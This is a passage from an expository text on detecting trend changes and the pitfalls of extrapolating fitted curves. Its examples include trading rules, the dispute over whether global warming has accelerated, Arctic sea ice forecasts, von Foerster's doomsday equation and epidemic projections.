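100, 103, 103, 107, 110, 109, 112, 116, 117, 113, 115, 121, 124, 127, 127, 130, 129, 125, 125, 122, 119, 119

One trader sells when the two-week average price falls below the four-week average and buys when it rises back above. In week 11 the short average is 114 and the long one 115.25, so the trader sells at 115. The price then resumes its rise, the averages cross back a week later, and the trader buys again at 121. The next sell signal comes at 125 in week 18, two weeks after the top. Another trader, who uses four-week and ten-week averages, gets no false alarm but doesn't sell until week 21, at 119. The faster trader lost 6 on the false alarm and gained 6 by selling sooner at the end. The two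 finish level before trading costs, but the faster trader has paid for three trades instead of one.

In a steady rise of b a week, averages over m and n weeks are b(n − m)/2 apart. Noise that is independent from week to week, with a standard deviation of σ, gives this gap a standard deviation of σ√(1/m − 1/n). Without noise, the faster trader's averages are 2 points apart and the slower trader's are 6. If σ is 2, the gap's standard deviation is about 1 point for the faster trader and 0.8 for the slower one. The faster trader's short average is therefore below the long one in about 2 percent of weeks, and the slower trader's almost never is. But after a real turn, the slower trader's wider gap takes longer to close.

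Better methods face the same trade-off. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed one for factory inspectors, who need to know when a machine has gone out of adjustment. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. For a change of known size, no method with equally rare false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay.

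In the earlier stock-market example, shares beat a savings account by an average of 6 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 18 percent. If that average drops to −6, Page's method takes about 2.2 years to detect the change when it is set to allow one false alarm every five years on average, and 5.1 years when it is set to allow one every 20 years. If the average drops to −30, the delays are still about 0.8 and 1.4 years.

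### Tests of the head-and-shoulders

In 1995 the economists Carol Osler and Kevin Chang tested the head-and-shoulders pattern on six currencies against the dollar, using daily exchange rates from 1973 to 1994. They turned the descriptions in trading manuals into a computer program that traded when the price crossed the neckline and used only information available at the time. They ran the program on 10,000 artificial series for each currency, made by drawing the real daily changes in random order, to see how much it would earn by luck.

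The head-and-shoulders program made statistically significant profits in the German mark and the Japanese yen, but not in the pound, the Canadian dollar, the French franc or the Swiss franc. If the rule were useless and the six tests independent, two or more would pass at the 5 percent level only about 3 percent of the time. However, the mark and the Swiss franc usually moved together against the dollar, so it is hard to see why a real signal would work for only one of them. In 1999 Chang and Osler reported that simpler rules, such as moving averages, had earned more. In US shares, Osler found unusually heavy trading when the pattern appeared but no profit in following it.

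Lo, Mamaysky and Wang asked in 2000 whether returns after a pattern differ from returns at other times. They applied their computer definitions of ten patterns to samples of US shares from 1962 to 1996. A peak can be recognized only after the price has fallen from it, so they measured the return on a single day, three trading days after the pattern was complete. After all ten patterns, the returns on Nasdaq shares were distributed significantly differently from usual. For shares on the New York and American exchanges, the difference was significant after seven patterns by one test and after five by another, with the head-and-shoulders included both times.

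This is evidence that the patterns contain some information, but not that anyone can profit from it. A distribution can differ because returns are more spread out than usual, which doesn't tell a trader whether to buy or sell. Lo and colleagues said their result did not necessarily imply trading profits.

### A line with one bend

Statisticians more often look for a changepoint after the event. The simplest model is a line with one bend:

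x(t) = α + βt + Δ · max(0, t − c) + e(t)

The slope is β up to date c and β + Δ afterwards, and the two parts meet at c. If c is known in advance, the analyst divides the estimate of Δ by its standard error, allowing for autocorrelation. If c is unknown, the analyst calculates this ratio for every possible date and keeps the largest absolute value. Searching in this way makes the usual threshold too low. To find the right one, the analyst simulates many series with a straight trend and realistic noise, repeats the search on each, and takes the value that only 5 percent of the results exceed.

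*A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) used this test to check whether warming has sped up since the 1970s. For yearly temperatures from 1970 to 2023 in HadCRUT5, the current British record, 100,000 simulated series gave a threshold of 3.11, compared with 2.01 for a date fixed in advance. With a fixed date, a t test would reach 3.11 by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time. Being free to choose the date raises that to about 5 percent, some 16 times as likely.

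The largest ratio in the real record was 1.53, for a bend in 2012, which is below both thresholds. The fitted warming rate rose from 0.19 to 0.29 °C per decade at the bend, but it would have had to reach 0.39 for the change to be significant. The team also searched four records going back to 1850 or 1880 for any number of changes. When the fitted lines had to meet, they found one change in each record, between 1967 and 1973, and none later. When they ignored autocorrelation and allowed gaps between the lines, HadCRUT5 appeared to show an acceleration in 2012, which they regard as spurious.

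They acknowledged that the test could have missed a change. With data to 2024, the warming rate would have had to rise by at least 55 percent for them to detect it in any of the records. In HadCRUT5, the minimum was 84 percent for a change in 2010 and 133 percent for one in 2015. The test would detect a change of exactly the minimum size only about half the time.

A smaller change is quite plausible. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*, which covers the 2026 edition of an annual set of climate indicators, gives a current warming rate of 0.27 °C per decade. That is about 50 percent above the 0.18 or so of earlier decades. In Skeptical Science's *The great acceleration debate*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather wrote in 2025 that the rise he expected was well below what the test needed to detect an acceleration. The failure to detect one was therefore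 weak evidence that warming had not accelerated.

### Removing El Niño, volcanoes and the sun

Researchers can make the test more sensitive by waiting for more data or by reducing the noise. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) did the latter in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*. They treat temperature as a smooth curve plus the delayed effects of sea-surface temperature in the tropical Pacific, volcanic dust high in the atmosphere, and sunspots, all of which scientists measure independently. First they smooth the temperatures over about 20 years. Then they find the delays and effect sizes that best account for what is left, subtract these effects from the original data, and smooth again. After four rounds, the results barely changed.

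In the adjusted data, the test for a bend showed an acceleration with over 99 percent confidence in all five records, with the bend falling between February 2013 and February 2014. A quadratic curve, in which the warming rate rises steadily from 1970, also showed an acceleration, with over 98 percent confidence in every record. With the unadjusted data to 2024, both tests fell short of 95 percent confidence.

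The test gains sensitivity because its ratio is inversely proportional to the size of the noise. If the noise in HadCRUT5 had been half as large but the change of slope the same, the 2024 study's ratio would have doubled from 1.53 to 3.06, almost reaching the threshold.

Foster and Rahmstorf published the original version of their adjustment method in 2011, when it showed steady warming. This makes the adjustment less suspicious than if they had thought of it only after the raw data failed. Beaulieu found it reassuring that all five records agree, as Ayesha Tandon reported for Carbon Brief in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (2026). But the records describe the same weather and share many of the same thermometers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

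### Two incompatible rates

The quadratic curve gives a current warming rate of 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade, depending on the record. The line with a bend gives 0.34 to 0.42 °C. Foster and Rahmstorf say the two models can't both be right. Each test rejects a constant rate, but neither establishes that its alternative is true.

The quadratic's final rate is lower than the bent line's by about as much as one would expect if the bent line is closer to the truth. In the adjusted NASA record, the bent line's rate is 0.17 °C per decade before April 2013 and 0.36 afterwards. A quadratic fitted to a noiseless line with that bend would end at about 0.27, which is what Foster and Rahmstorf's quadratic gives for NASA. A quadratic can't match a late change in rate, so it spreads the increase over the whole period. If the rate had risen steadily since 1970, the best-fitting single bend would be near the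 middle of the record, in the late 1990s, rather than in 2013. Straight lines fitted to moving ten-year periods also agree better with the bent line than with the quadratic. Foster and Rahmstorf conclude that the quadratic is good for testing whether warming has accelerated but poor for estimating the current rate.

Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that if the rate of warming rises smoothly, a test for a break will still report one once the record is long enough. A gradual increase over the past 15 or 20 years could look much like a sudden one, so a break dated to 2013 doesn't mean something happened that year.

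### Objections to the adjusted data

Robert Lund, a statistician and one of Beaulieu's co-authors, objected that anyone who removes El Niño's effect has to account for the uncertainty this introduces, which Foster and Rahmstorf had not done. Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'* quotes him as saying of the recent acceleration, "There is no statistical evidence of that". Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but makes the same criticism. The test treats the adjusted temperatures as measurements, although they are estimates of what the temperature would have been without El Niño. If the adjustment removed too little of the warmth of 2023 and 2024, the remainder would be at the end of the record, where it most affects the final slope.

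Foster and Rahmstorf admit that the adjustment is approximate and that some of El Niño's effect on those two years may remain. When they left both years out, the NASA and NOAA records still showed an acceleration with 95 percent confidence, but the other three did not.

Lenssen also objects that the study doesn't test any mechanism. Without knowing why the warming sped up, nobody can say whether it will continue at the new rate. Beaulieu likewise warned that the acceleration might be temporary. The leading explanation is that countries have cut air pollution, which had been reflecting sunlight and masking part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that the total human influence on the Earth's energy balance grew by 0.6 watts per square meter per decade in 2010–2019, up from 0.4 in the decade before, but they describe this explanation only as likely.

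Climate models do show some acceleration over these years. In the simulations Lenssen examined, the average trend rose from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025. But the trends in individual simulations overlapped so much between the two periods that he would expect such a change to be hard to detect in a single record like the observed one. The climate scientist Michael Mann, quoted by Tandon, denied that warming had accelerated over the past ten years and attributed the recent heat spikes to El Niño.

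### The dispute later in 2026

Triacca and Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, argue that Foster and Rahmstorf's noise model leaves a seasonal pattern in the monthly data, which could produce false changepoints. Using a different test and a noise model that allows for the seasons, they found bends within a month of the original dates in all five records, significant at the 1 percent level. This resolves the concern about seasonal noise but not Lund's objection, because they used the same adjusted data.

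Vera-Valdés comes closer to answering him by estimating the trend together with the effects of El Niño and the sun, so that any doubt about the size of those effects becomes part of the uncertainty about the trend. With data to 2025, Vera-Valdés found significant acceleration in all five records, whether he fitted a quadratic or a curve that bends more gently. But estimating everything together doesn't help if the Pacific index misses part of El Niño's effect.

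He also corrected for repeated testing, a problem climate scientists share with chartists, who check for a signal every time a new price arrives. He ran his test on 432 periods, all beginning in 1970 and ending in each month from January 1990 to December 2025. He raised the threshold so that a steady trend would have only a 5 percent chance of producing any false alarms across all the tests. The table shows when the gentler curve first indicated an acceleration.

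| Record | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | March 2016 | September 2023 |
| NOAA | May 2017 | July 2023 |
| ERA5 | December 2017 | July 2024 |
| HadCRUT5 | December 2019 | never |
| Berkeley Earth | July 2023 | never |

Without the adjustments for El Niño and the sun, no record passed the test in any month once the correction was applied. The correction is right for someone who would have announced an acceleration at the first positive result, but it is stricter than necessary for a researcher who tests the record once, in 2026, for reasons unrelated to the latest temperatures. Few researchers are in that position, because the heat of 2023 and 2024 drew so many of them to the question.

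The bend is now close to statistically significant even in the raw data. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, applied the test for a bend to unadjusted temperatures through 2025. For the average of six data sets, the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The p-values for the individual data sets ranged from 0.02 to 0.13, and only NOAA and NASA were below 0.05. When he included El Niño, volcanoes and the sun in the same model, the p-value fell below 0.001.

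Hausfather mainly discussed a paper by Jin and Pu that claimed to find a significant doubling of the warming rate without any adjustment. He believes that warming has accelerated but rejects their test, which repeats two mistakes made in arguments for the supposed pause. They tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015 and chose the one with the strongest contrast, apparently without correcting for having tried so many. They also fitted separate lines before and after that year, and the later line starts 0.11 °C below the end of the earlier one, which makes it steeper. In Hausfather's data, the separate line for 2011–2025 rises by 0.41 °C per decade, while a line that has to meet the earlier one rises by 0.32 °C.

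To measure how often this procedure detects a false acceleration, Hausfather applied it to 5,000 artificial records that warmed at a steady 0.20 °C per decade. Depending on how he compared the trends, 22 to 34 percent of the records showed a significant acceleration. With a proper test, at most 5 percent would have.

Other researchers have looked for acceleration region by region. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) reports that it appears earlier and more clearly in some regions, especially at high latitudes, than in the global average. Testing many regions also creates many chances of a false alarm, so scattered positive results would be weak evidence of acceleration. *Space-time signatures of surface warming accelerations since 1970* (Beaulieu, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes coherent areas of acceleration, which are harder to attribute to chance.

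### How fast the planet is warming now

*The kinematics of global warming* (Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés, 2026) gives the newest estimates, using data to August 2026. In its preferred model, the acceleration of warming drifts at random from month to month, by an amount estimated from the data, so the warming has no fixed shape. The paper compares this model with a flexible curve that gives the most weight to nearby years, and with the usual quadratic and bent line. The table shows its results beside the earlier ones, with the range across the temperature records. All the estimates adjust for El Niño and changes in the sun's output.

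| Study and model | Data to | Current rate, °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Rahmstorf, quadratic | 2024 | 0.25–0.29 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf, one bend | 2024 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vera-Valdés, gentler curve | 2025 | 0.25–0.28 |
| Vera-Valdés, quadratic | 2025 | 0.28–0.32 |
| Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés, quadratic | August 2026 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés, one bend | August 2026 | 0.32–0.39 |
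| Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés, preferred model | August 2026 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés, flexible curve | August 2026 | 0.45–0.56 |

Estimates of the current warming rate depend more on the choice of model than on the choice of temperature record. Models that are freer to follow the most recent years give higher estimates. Continued acceleration would produce this pattern, but the same flexibility makes the higher estimates more sensitive to a few hot years. For HadCRUT5, the preferred model's 90 percent interval runs from 0.29 to 0.57 °C per decade. In simulations, that model estimated the current rate more accurately than the others, even when the true path was quadratic or had a single bend. But it tended to show continuing acceleration after a single abrupt change, because it spreads the change over several years.

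Foster and Rahmstorf's paper attracted most attention for its statement that the world would pass 1.5 °C of warming by 2030. Lenssen called this a prediction. Foster replied under the post that it was conditional on warming continuing at the pace of the last decade. Whether it does depends partly on how quickly emissions fall.

The dispute about the rate makes little difference to when the world reaches 1.5 °C, because the threshold is so close. Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés put the underlying warming at about 1.42 °C in mid-2026. From there, the world would reach 1.5 °C around the end of 2028 at 0.35 °C per decade, in 2029 at 0.27, and in 2030 at the old rate of 0.20. At the same three rates, it would reach 2 °C in about 2043, 2048 or 2055, respectively.

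## Projecting a fitted cycle or curve

Estimates of the current warming rate differ because several curves fit the same temperatures. When forecasters extend such curves, the differences grow. A close fit to the past is weak evidence for a forecast if other curves fit about as well but give different predictions.

### Four curves through eight points

Suppose that a quantity takes these invented values in years 0 to 7:

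100, 107, 110, 118, 121, 129, 131, 139

A straight line adds the same amount each year, and an exponential adds the same percentage. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts like an exponential but slows as it approaches a ceiling K:

x(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here r sets the speed of growth and m is the year the curve reaches half of K. The table shows each fitted curve's typical distance from the eight values (the root-mean-square error) and what the curve predicts.

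| Curve | Typical error | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.2 | 144 | 154 | 208 | 262 |
| Exponential | 1.4 | 146 | 160 | 251 | 396 |
| S-curve, ceiling 200 | 1.3 | 143 | 151 | 181 | 194 |
| S-curve, ceiling 400 | 1.3 | 145 | 157 | 221 | 281 |

The line fits best, but by far too small a margin to matter. The forecasts for year 8 are within about 3 points of one another, so another year of data would hardly help choose between them. By year 30, the highest forecast is twice the lowest. Doubling the ceiling barely changes the fit, so the data also provide almost no information about where the ceiling is.

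Calculating a margin of error from any one of these curves means assuming that the curve is right. The margin leaves out the differences between the rows, which are much larger than the noise at long range.

Improving the fit can make the forecast worse. A polynomial with eight adjustable numbers passes exactly through all eight points, and its forecast for year 8 is 482.

### Elliott waves

In 1938 Ralph Nelson Elliott, a retired accountant, published a theory that share prices repeat one basic shape. A market advances in five waves, three up and two down, and then corrects in three. Each wave consists of smaller waves of the same kind, so the pattern should appear in charts covering an hour or a century. An analyst who can tell which wave the market is in should be able to project the next one.

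Elliott's followers have three firm rules for the five-wave advance. Wave 2 can't undo all of wave 1, wave 3 can't be the shortest of the three upward waves, and wave 4 can't fall back into the price range of wave 1. These rules are easy to satisfy by chance. Suppose an analyst marks the swings in a driftless random walk, ignoring reversals below some minimum size. Each swing then has that minimum length plus a random extra amount, and successive swings are independent. If five successive swings have lengths L1 to L5, the rules require that L2 is less than L1, that L3 is greater than L2 + L4, and that L3 is not the shortest of L1, L3 and L5. The probability of all this is

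e⁻¹/6 − e⁻³/48 ≈ 0.06

A random chart with 100 marked swings will therefore contain about six valid Elliott patterns, counting both upward and downward ones. An analyst who finds none in a convenient place can change the minimum swing size and get a new set of swings.

The theory is hard to test because two analysts can count the same chart differently, and an analyst whose forecast fails can blame the count rather than the theory. A researcher who programs the rules tests only one version of them. Individual forecasts are easier to judge. Robert Prechter, the best-known Elliott analyst, became famous for predicting the bull market of the 1980s. In July 2010, with the Dow near 9,700, he told The New York Times that it would probably fall well below 1,000 within about six years. Six years later the Dow was above 18,000. Neither that failure nor his success in the 1980s is enough to show whether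 the theory works.

### Fibonacci retracements

Elliott connected his waves with the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The ratio of one number to the next approaches 0.618. Chartists expect a market that has risen to lose a related fraction of its gain before rising again. The usual fractions are 23.6, 38.2, 50, 61.8 and 78.6 percent, although 50 percent isn't a Fibonacci ratio. After a rise from 100 to 150, chartists look for the fall to end near 138.2, 130.9, 125, 119.1 or 110.7.

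With so many levels, some will be close to the turning point by chance. If a turn within 3 percentage points of a level counts as a success, the five levels cover 30 percent of the range. Dow's three-eighths rule gives 37.5 percent, which nobody could distinguish from 38.2 percent on a real chart.

In 2006, Roy Batchelor and Richard Ramyar tested whether the swings in most of a century of the Dow followed Fibonacci ratios or simple fractions such as a half and two-thirds. They compared the size and duration of each swing with those of the one before and checked whether the resulting ratios clustered around these values. To see what chance would produce, they made artificial price histories by reshuffling blocks of the real one. A few ratios turned up unusually often, but no more than one would expect from so many tests.

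The best argument for Fibonacci levels is that many traders place orders there. Carol Osler found some evidence of a similar effect in currency markets, where exchange rates reversed more often than usual at the support and resistance levels that dealers had published. She later traced part of this to customers' orders at round numbers. Such orders are a reason to expect reversals at a price of 1.50, but not at the point where a price has lost 61.8 percent of its last rise.

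### The chart that matched 1929

Some chartists expect a whole episode to repeat. In early 2014, a widely shared chart overlaid the Dow of the previous year and a half on the Dow of 1928–29. The two lines moved closely together, and the recent one ended just before the point where the older one crashed.

The chart used a separate vertical scale for each period, which can make any two rises look equally steep. The Dow doubled from 191 at its low in February 1928 to 381 at its peak in September 1929, but rose 37 percent from about 12,100 at its low in June 2012 to 16,577 at the end of 2013. *Charts and technical analysis*, a post on the blog Mathematical Investor, reports that the parallel largely disappeared when the journalist Matthew O'Brien redrew the chart with proper scaling.

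Stretching a line doesn't change its correlation with another, so the two periods might be closely correlated on any scale. But Yule found correlations above 0.9 or below −0.9 in 16 of his 600 pairs of random walks. If half of those were positive, about one pair in 75 had a correlation above 0.9. The century before 2014 contains more than 60 separate periods of 18 months and far more overlapping ones, so anyone who searches it for a match will probably find one.

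Even a real match with 1929 would be only one precedent. The Dow lost 48 percent within ten weeks of its peak that year, but it rose about 8 percent in 2014.

### Cycles fitted to the temperature of Svalbard

People also look for repeating waves in climate records, usually with Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves of different lengths. This works on any series, because about 50 waves will reproduce any 100 yearly values exactly. Even a few waves can fit surprisingly well. In 100 independent random values, the three strongest waves account for about 22 percent of the variation on average. In a random walk, the three slowest account for about 80 percent.

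Humlum, Solheim and Stordahl (2011), in *Identifying natural contributions to late Holocene climate change*, used Fourier analysis and the related wavelet method to find cycles in temperature records, and promised a "testable forecast of future climate". In one record, which began in 1912 on the Norwegian Arctic archipelago of Svalbard, they found dominant periods of about 68, 26 and 17 years. The record covered fewer than one and a half 68-year cycles, so it could not show that this cycle repeats. They projected that the warming of the late twentieth century would not continue in Svalbard for the next 20 to 25 years.

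Benestad (2011), in *Curve-fitting and natural cycles*, tested the method on the other record in the study, a temperature series from a Greenland ice core. Humlum and his colleagues had fitted three cycles and a trend to its last 4,000 years. Benestad extended their curve back to the end of the last ice age and compared it with the earlier data they had left out. With the trend included, the curve quickly diverged from the temperatures. He removed the trend to give the curve a better chance of matching, but the fit was still poor.

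The method works only while no outside influence changes, and a forecast for the twenty-first century can't assume that. This limit applies even if the melting of the great ice sheets affected the early part of the record and the cycles that began later are real.

Humlum and his colleagues also noticed that their 8.7-year cycle was close to an 8.85-year cycle in the Moon's orbit, and suggested that the Moon might shift warm and cold water around the oceans. Benestad objects that there are so many planetary periods that a match with one of them is almost guaranteed.

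Solheim, Stordahl and Humlum also made a bolder forecast in *Solar activity and Svalbard temperatures* (2011). They used the length of each solar cycle to predict the temperature during the next, and expected Svalbard to be 3.5 °C (± 2 °C) colder on average in 2009–2020 than in the previous cycle.

Svalbard became warmer instead. The yearly average temperature at Svalbard Airport was −6.7 °C in 1961–1990 and about −0.1 °C in 2016, and the summers of 2022, 2023 and 2024 each set a record for warmth. The projection of no further warming runs until the 2030s, but only a very large cooling could now make it correct.

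### Akasofu's line and wave

In a 2013 paper, the geophysicist Syun-Ichi Akasofu described global temperature with a similar formula, a straight line rising by 0.5 °C per century plus a wave of 0.2 °C above and below it, with a period of 50 to 60 years. He attributed the line to recovery from the Little Ice Age, a cool period that ended in the nineteenth century, and the wave to slow changes in the Pacific. The wave had peaked around 1880, 1940 and 2000, so he thought its decline had halted the warming.

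With a 60-year period, the formula gives these changes since 2000:

| Year | Line | Wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | +0.07 °C | −0.16 °C | −0.09 °C |
| 2025 | +0.13 °C | −0.37 °C | −0.25 °C |

The forecast looked respectable in 2013, because the planet had warmed only slowly since 2000 and its error of one or two tenths of a degree was hardly more than the normal variation from year to year. But by 2025 the underlying temperature had risen by about half a degree, so the formula was wrong by around 0.75 °C.

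Akasofu had only two full cycles to work from. Slutzky's sums of lottery digits followed a regular wave for six cycles before the pattern broke down. The apparent wave in the temperature record also has other possible explanations. Industrial haze, for example, reflected more sunlight in the decades after 1940. If that caused part of the mid-century pause, there was no reason to expect the pause to recur on schedule.

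### An ice-free Arctic by 2020

Humlum and Akasofu underestimated change, but some forecasts of Arctic sea ice overestimated it. Satellites have measured the ice's extent since 1979, and the yearly low comes in September. After record lows in 2007 and 2012, some scientists predicted an ice-free summer, which by convention means less than 1 million square kilometers of ice, before 2020. England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, call these predictions "overly alarmist" in hindsight.

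A straight line fitted to the extents for 1993–2012, the period of fastest loss, ends at about 4.4 million square kilometers and reaches 1 million in the mid-2030s. The earlier dates came from the volume of the ice, which had shrunk faster than the extent because the ice was also thinner, or from curves that bent downward. In 2012 Wieslaw Maslowski and colleagues used a volume of about 9,000 cubic kilometers in the autumn of 2007 and a loss of more than 1,000 a year to project a nearly ice-free summer in 2016, plus or minus three years.

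The loss then slowed. England and colleagues found that from 2005 to 2024 the September extent fell by 0.29 or 0.35 million square kilometers per decade, depending on the data set. That is four to five times slower than in 1993–2012, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. The low in September 2026 was 4.60 million square kilometers, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). Extending the 1993–2012 line to that year would have given a little over 2 million.

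Concluding from the slowdown that the loss is over repeats the mistake in the other direction. The 20 lowest annual minimums on record all occurred in the last 20 years. *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman, 2026) finds no significant trend since 2007 but puts the typical minimum 34 percent below the early 1980s average. Such a record could result from a linear decline with large swings, a sudden drop in 2007, or a decline that levels off.

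England and colleagues used climate models to judge which future is more likely. In nearly 20 percent of the simulations, the ice declined as slowly as was observed in 2005–2024, even though greenhouse gases kept rising. The figure ranged from zero to about 40 percent across models. Since people noticed this period because it was slow, the chance of a similar pause somewhere in the record would be higher still. Most of the models indicated that natural swings had offset part of the loss, but they differed on whether the human contribution had slowed too.

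*Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary* (England, 2025) examines simulations that had similar pauses. The pause lasted another five years in nearly half of them and another ten years in about a quarter, but all of them eventually returned to the long-term decline. In the first five years after the pause, ice loss was on average 0.6 million square kilometers per decade faster than the long-term rate. A chartist who extended the recent flat line would miss the risk of this faster loss.

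The 20-year decline in winter Arctic sea ice had also become statistically insignificant, but Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026), in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, report that two very low winters made it significant again. At the winter peak, extent fell by 0.93 million square kilometers from 2024 to 2025, the largest one-year drop on record, and recovered only 0.30 million the next year. If two years can reverse the result of a 20-year test, neither result was very secure. Chan and colleagues found that 30-year trends showed a decline throughout.

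### Doomsday in November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in Science. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that population would become infinite on about that date if it kept growing as it had.

In an exponential, the growth rate stays the same. Von Foerster supposed that people cooperate, so a larger population finds better ways to support itself and grows faster. If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, then

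dN/dt = aN², which gives N = C/(T − t)

where a and C are constants. The population reaches infinity at the finite date T, and each doubling takes half the time that remains. The actual fit allowed a slightly different power, 0.99, and gave T = 2026.87, which falls in mid-November. It also happened to be von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke and points out that the paper gave an error of 5.5 years either way.

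The table compares the formula with the real population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula therefore passed an out-of-sample test for more than 30 years. A bibliography kept by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula's projection in 1994.

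The formula's failure was visible in growth rates before it was visible in the total population. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) dates the peak of population growth to the 1960s, just after the formula was published. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7 percent a year, while the actual rate was about 1.7 percent. The total still looked right only because the population had earlier been ahead of the formula.

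The 5.5-year error allowed for scatter around the curve but not for the possibility that the curve was wrong. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a doomsday around 2100 and a power of 1.17 also fits the data reasonably well, though less closely. If that curve passes through the 1960 population, it gives about 6 billion people in 2025 instead of 96 billion. A follow-up, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit to growth, and that version also fits.

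Von Foerster probably didn't expect the doomsday. Time reported in 1960 that he didn't really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster's paper was partly tongue-in-cheek and that he thought society would find a way to control its numbers. The paper was right if read as a claim that such growth could not last, but its readers could not have learned from the curve when or how the growth would end.

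### Epidemic curves

Epidemics grow roughly exponentially at first and eventually decline, so forecasts can be too high or too low. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The agency had presented its estimate as a scenario, and the alarm helped bring the aid that prevented it. But the scenario assumed that frightened people would not change their behavior.

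Projecting a curve that must eventually fall can be just as misleading. In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir fitted a symmetrical bell curve to AIDS cases in the United States. They concluded that the epidemic had already peaked and would end in the mid-1990s after about 200,000 cases. By 2000 doctors had reported more than 700,000 cases.

The best-known example from the COVID-19 pandemic is a chart of daily deaths in the United States that the White House Council of Economic Advisers published on May 5, 2020. One of its projections, labeled "cubic fit", fell almost to zero by the middle of May. About 1,500 people a day were still dying then, and more than 250,000 died in the rest of the year.

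A cubic is a polynomial whose highest power is t³. It can turn at most twice, and after its last turn it moves ever faster in the same direction. If deaths have risen and just begun to fall, a cubic fitted to them will project an ever steeper fall. The cubic does not represent infection, immunity or behavior. Deaths in an epidemic tend to fall by a similar percentage each week, which produces a long tail, and they can rise again when people resume contact.

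The council said it used curve fitting to summarize irregular data and make the chart easier to read. That is reasonable within the range of the data, but the curve on the chart extended beyond the last observation.

More elaborate curve fitting had similar trouble. In early April the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle, projected about 60,000 American deaths by August. Its model at the time fitted a curve in which deaths fell about as fast as they had risen. The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April.

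### What forecasting competitions have found

Forecasters can still use simple curves. Since 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized competitions in which forecasters predict data they haven't seen. The first used 1,001 time series, mostly from business and economics, and statistically sophisticated methods were generally no more accurate than simple ones. A competition with 3,003 series in 2000 gave much the same result.

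The simple methods that did well rarely extended a trend in full. The damped trend method, for example, makes each successive increase or decrease smaller. If a series stands at 100 and has been rising by 5 a year, a straight line predicts 150 after ten years. With damping of 10 percent a year, the increases are 4.5, 4.05 and so on, so the forecast is 129 after ten years and never exceeds 145. The Theta method, which won in 2000, amounts to a weighted average of past values plus half the long-run slope.

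A simple method has fewer numbers to estimate, so it fits less of the noise. Having the wrong shape also adds little error at short range, as the year 8 forecasts in the first table illustrate.

Complex methods have done better in later competitions. In 2018, a hybrid of a neural network and a simple smoothing method won a competition on 100,000 time series. It was about 10 percent more accurate than the standard benchmark, but the six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than the benchmark. In a 2020 competition to forecast sales at Walmart, the winning methods used machine learning and beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20 percent, helped by information on prices and promotions and by learning from thousands of related products at once. But fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark. In a competition on shares and funds in 2022–23, only about a quarter of the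 teams did better than a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability.

The competitions provide little evidence about how well methods forecast decades ahead. In the 2000 and 2018 competitions, the longest horizon was six years for yearly data and 18 months for monthly data. The scores are also averages over many series, most of which had no abrupt change during the test, so a method can win and still fail badly at a turning point.

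In 2009, Kesten Green, Scott Armstrong and Willie Soon argued that the best forecast of global temperature, even a century ahead, was no change. They found that, on data from 1851 to 1975, forecasts that assumed warming of 0.03 °C a year had errors more than seven times as large as no-change forecasts. But that rate was a projection for the twenty-first century, with much higher emissions, and nobody had proposed it for the nineteenth. A no-change forecast is hard to beat for next year's temperature, because one year's warming is small compared with the usual variation between years. Over 30 years, however, it would be about half a degree too low if warming continued at the rate seen since the 1970s.

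## Indicators that claim to foresee a collapse

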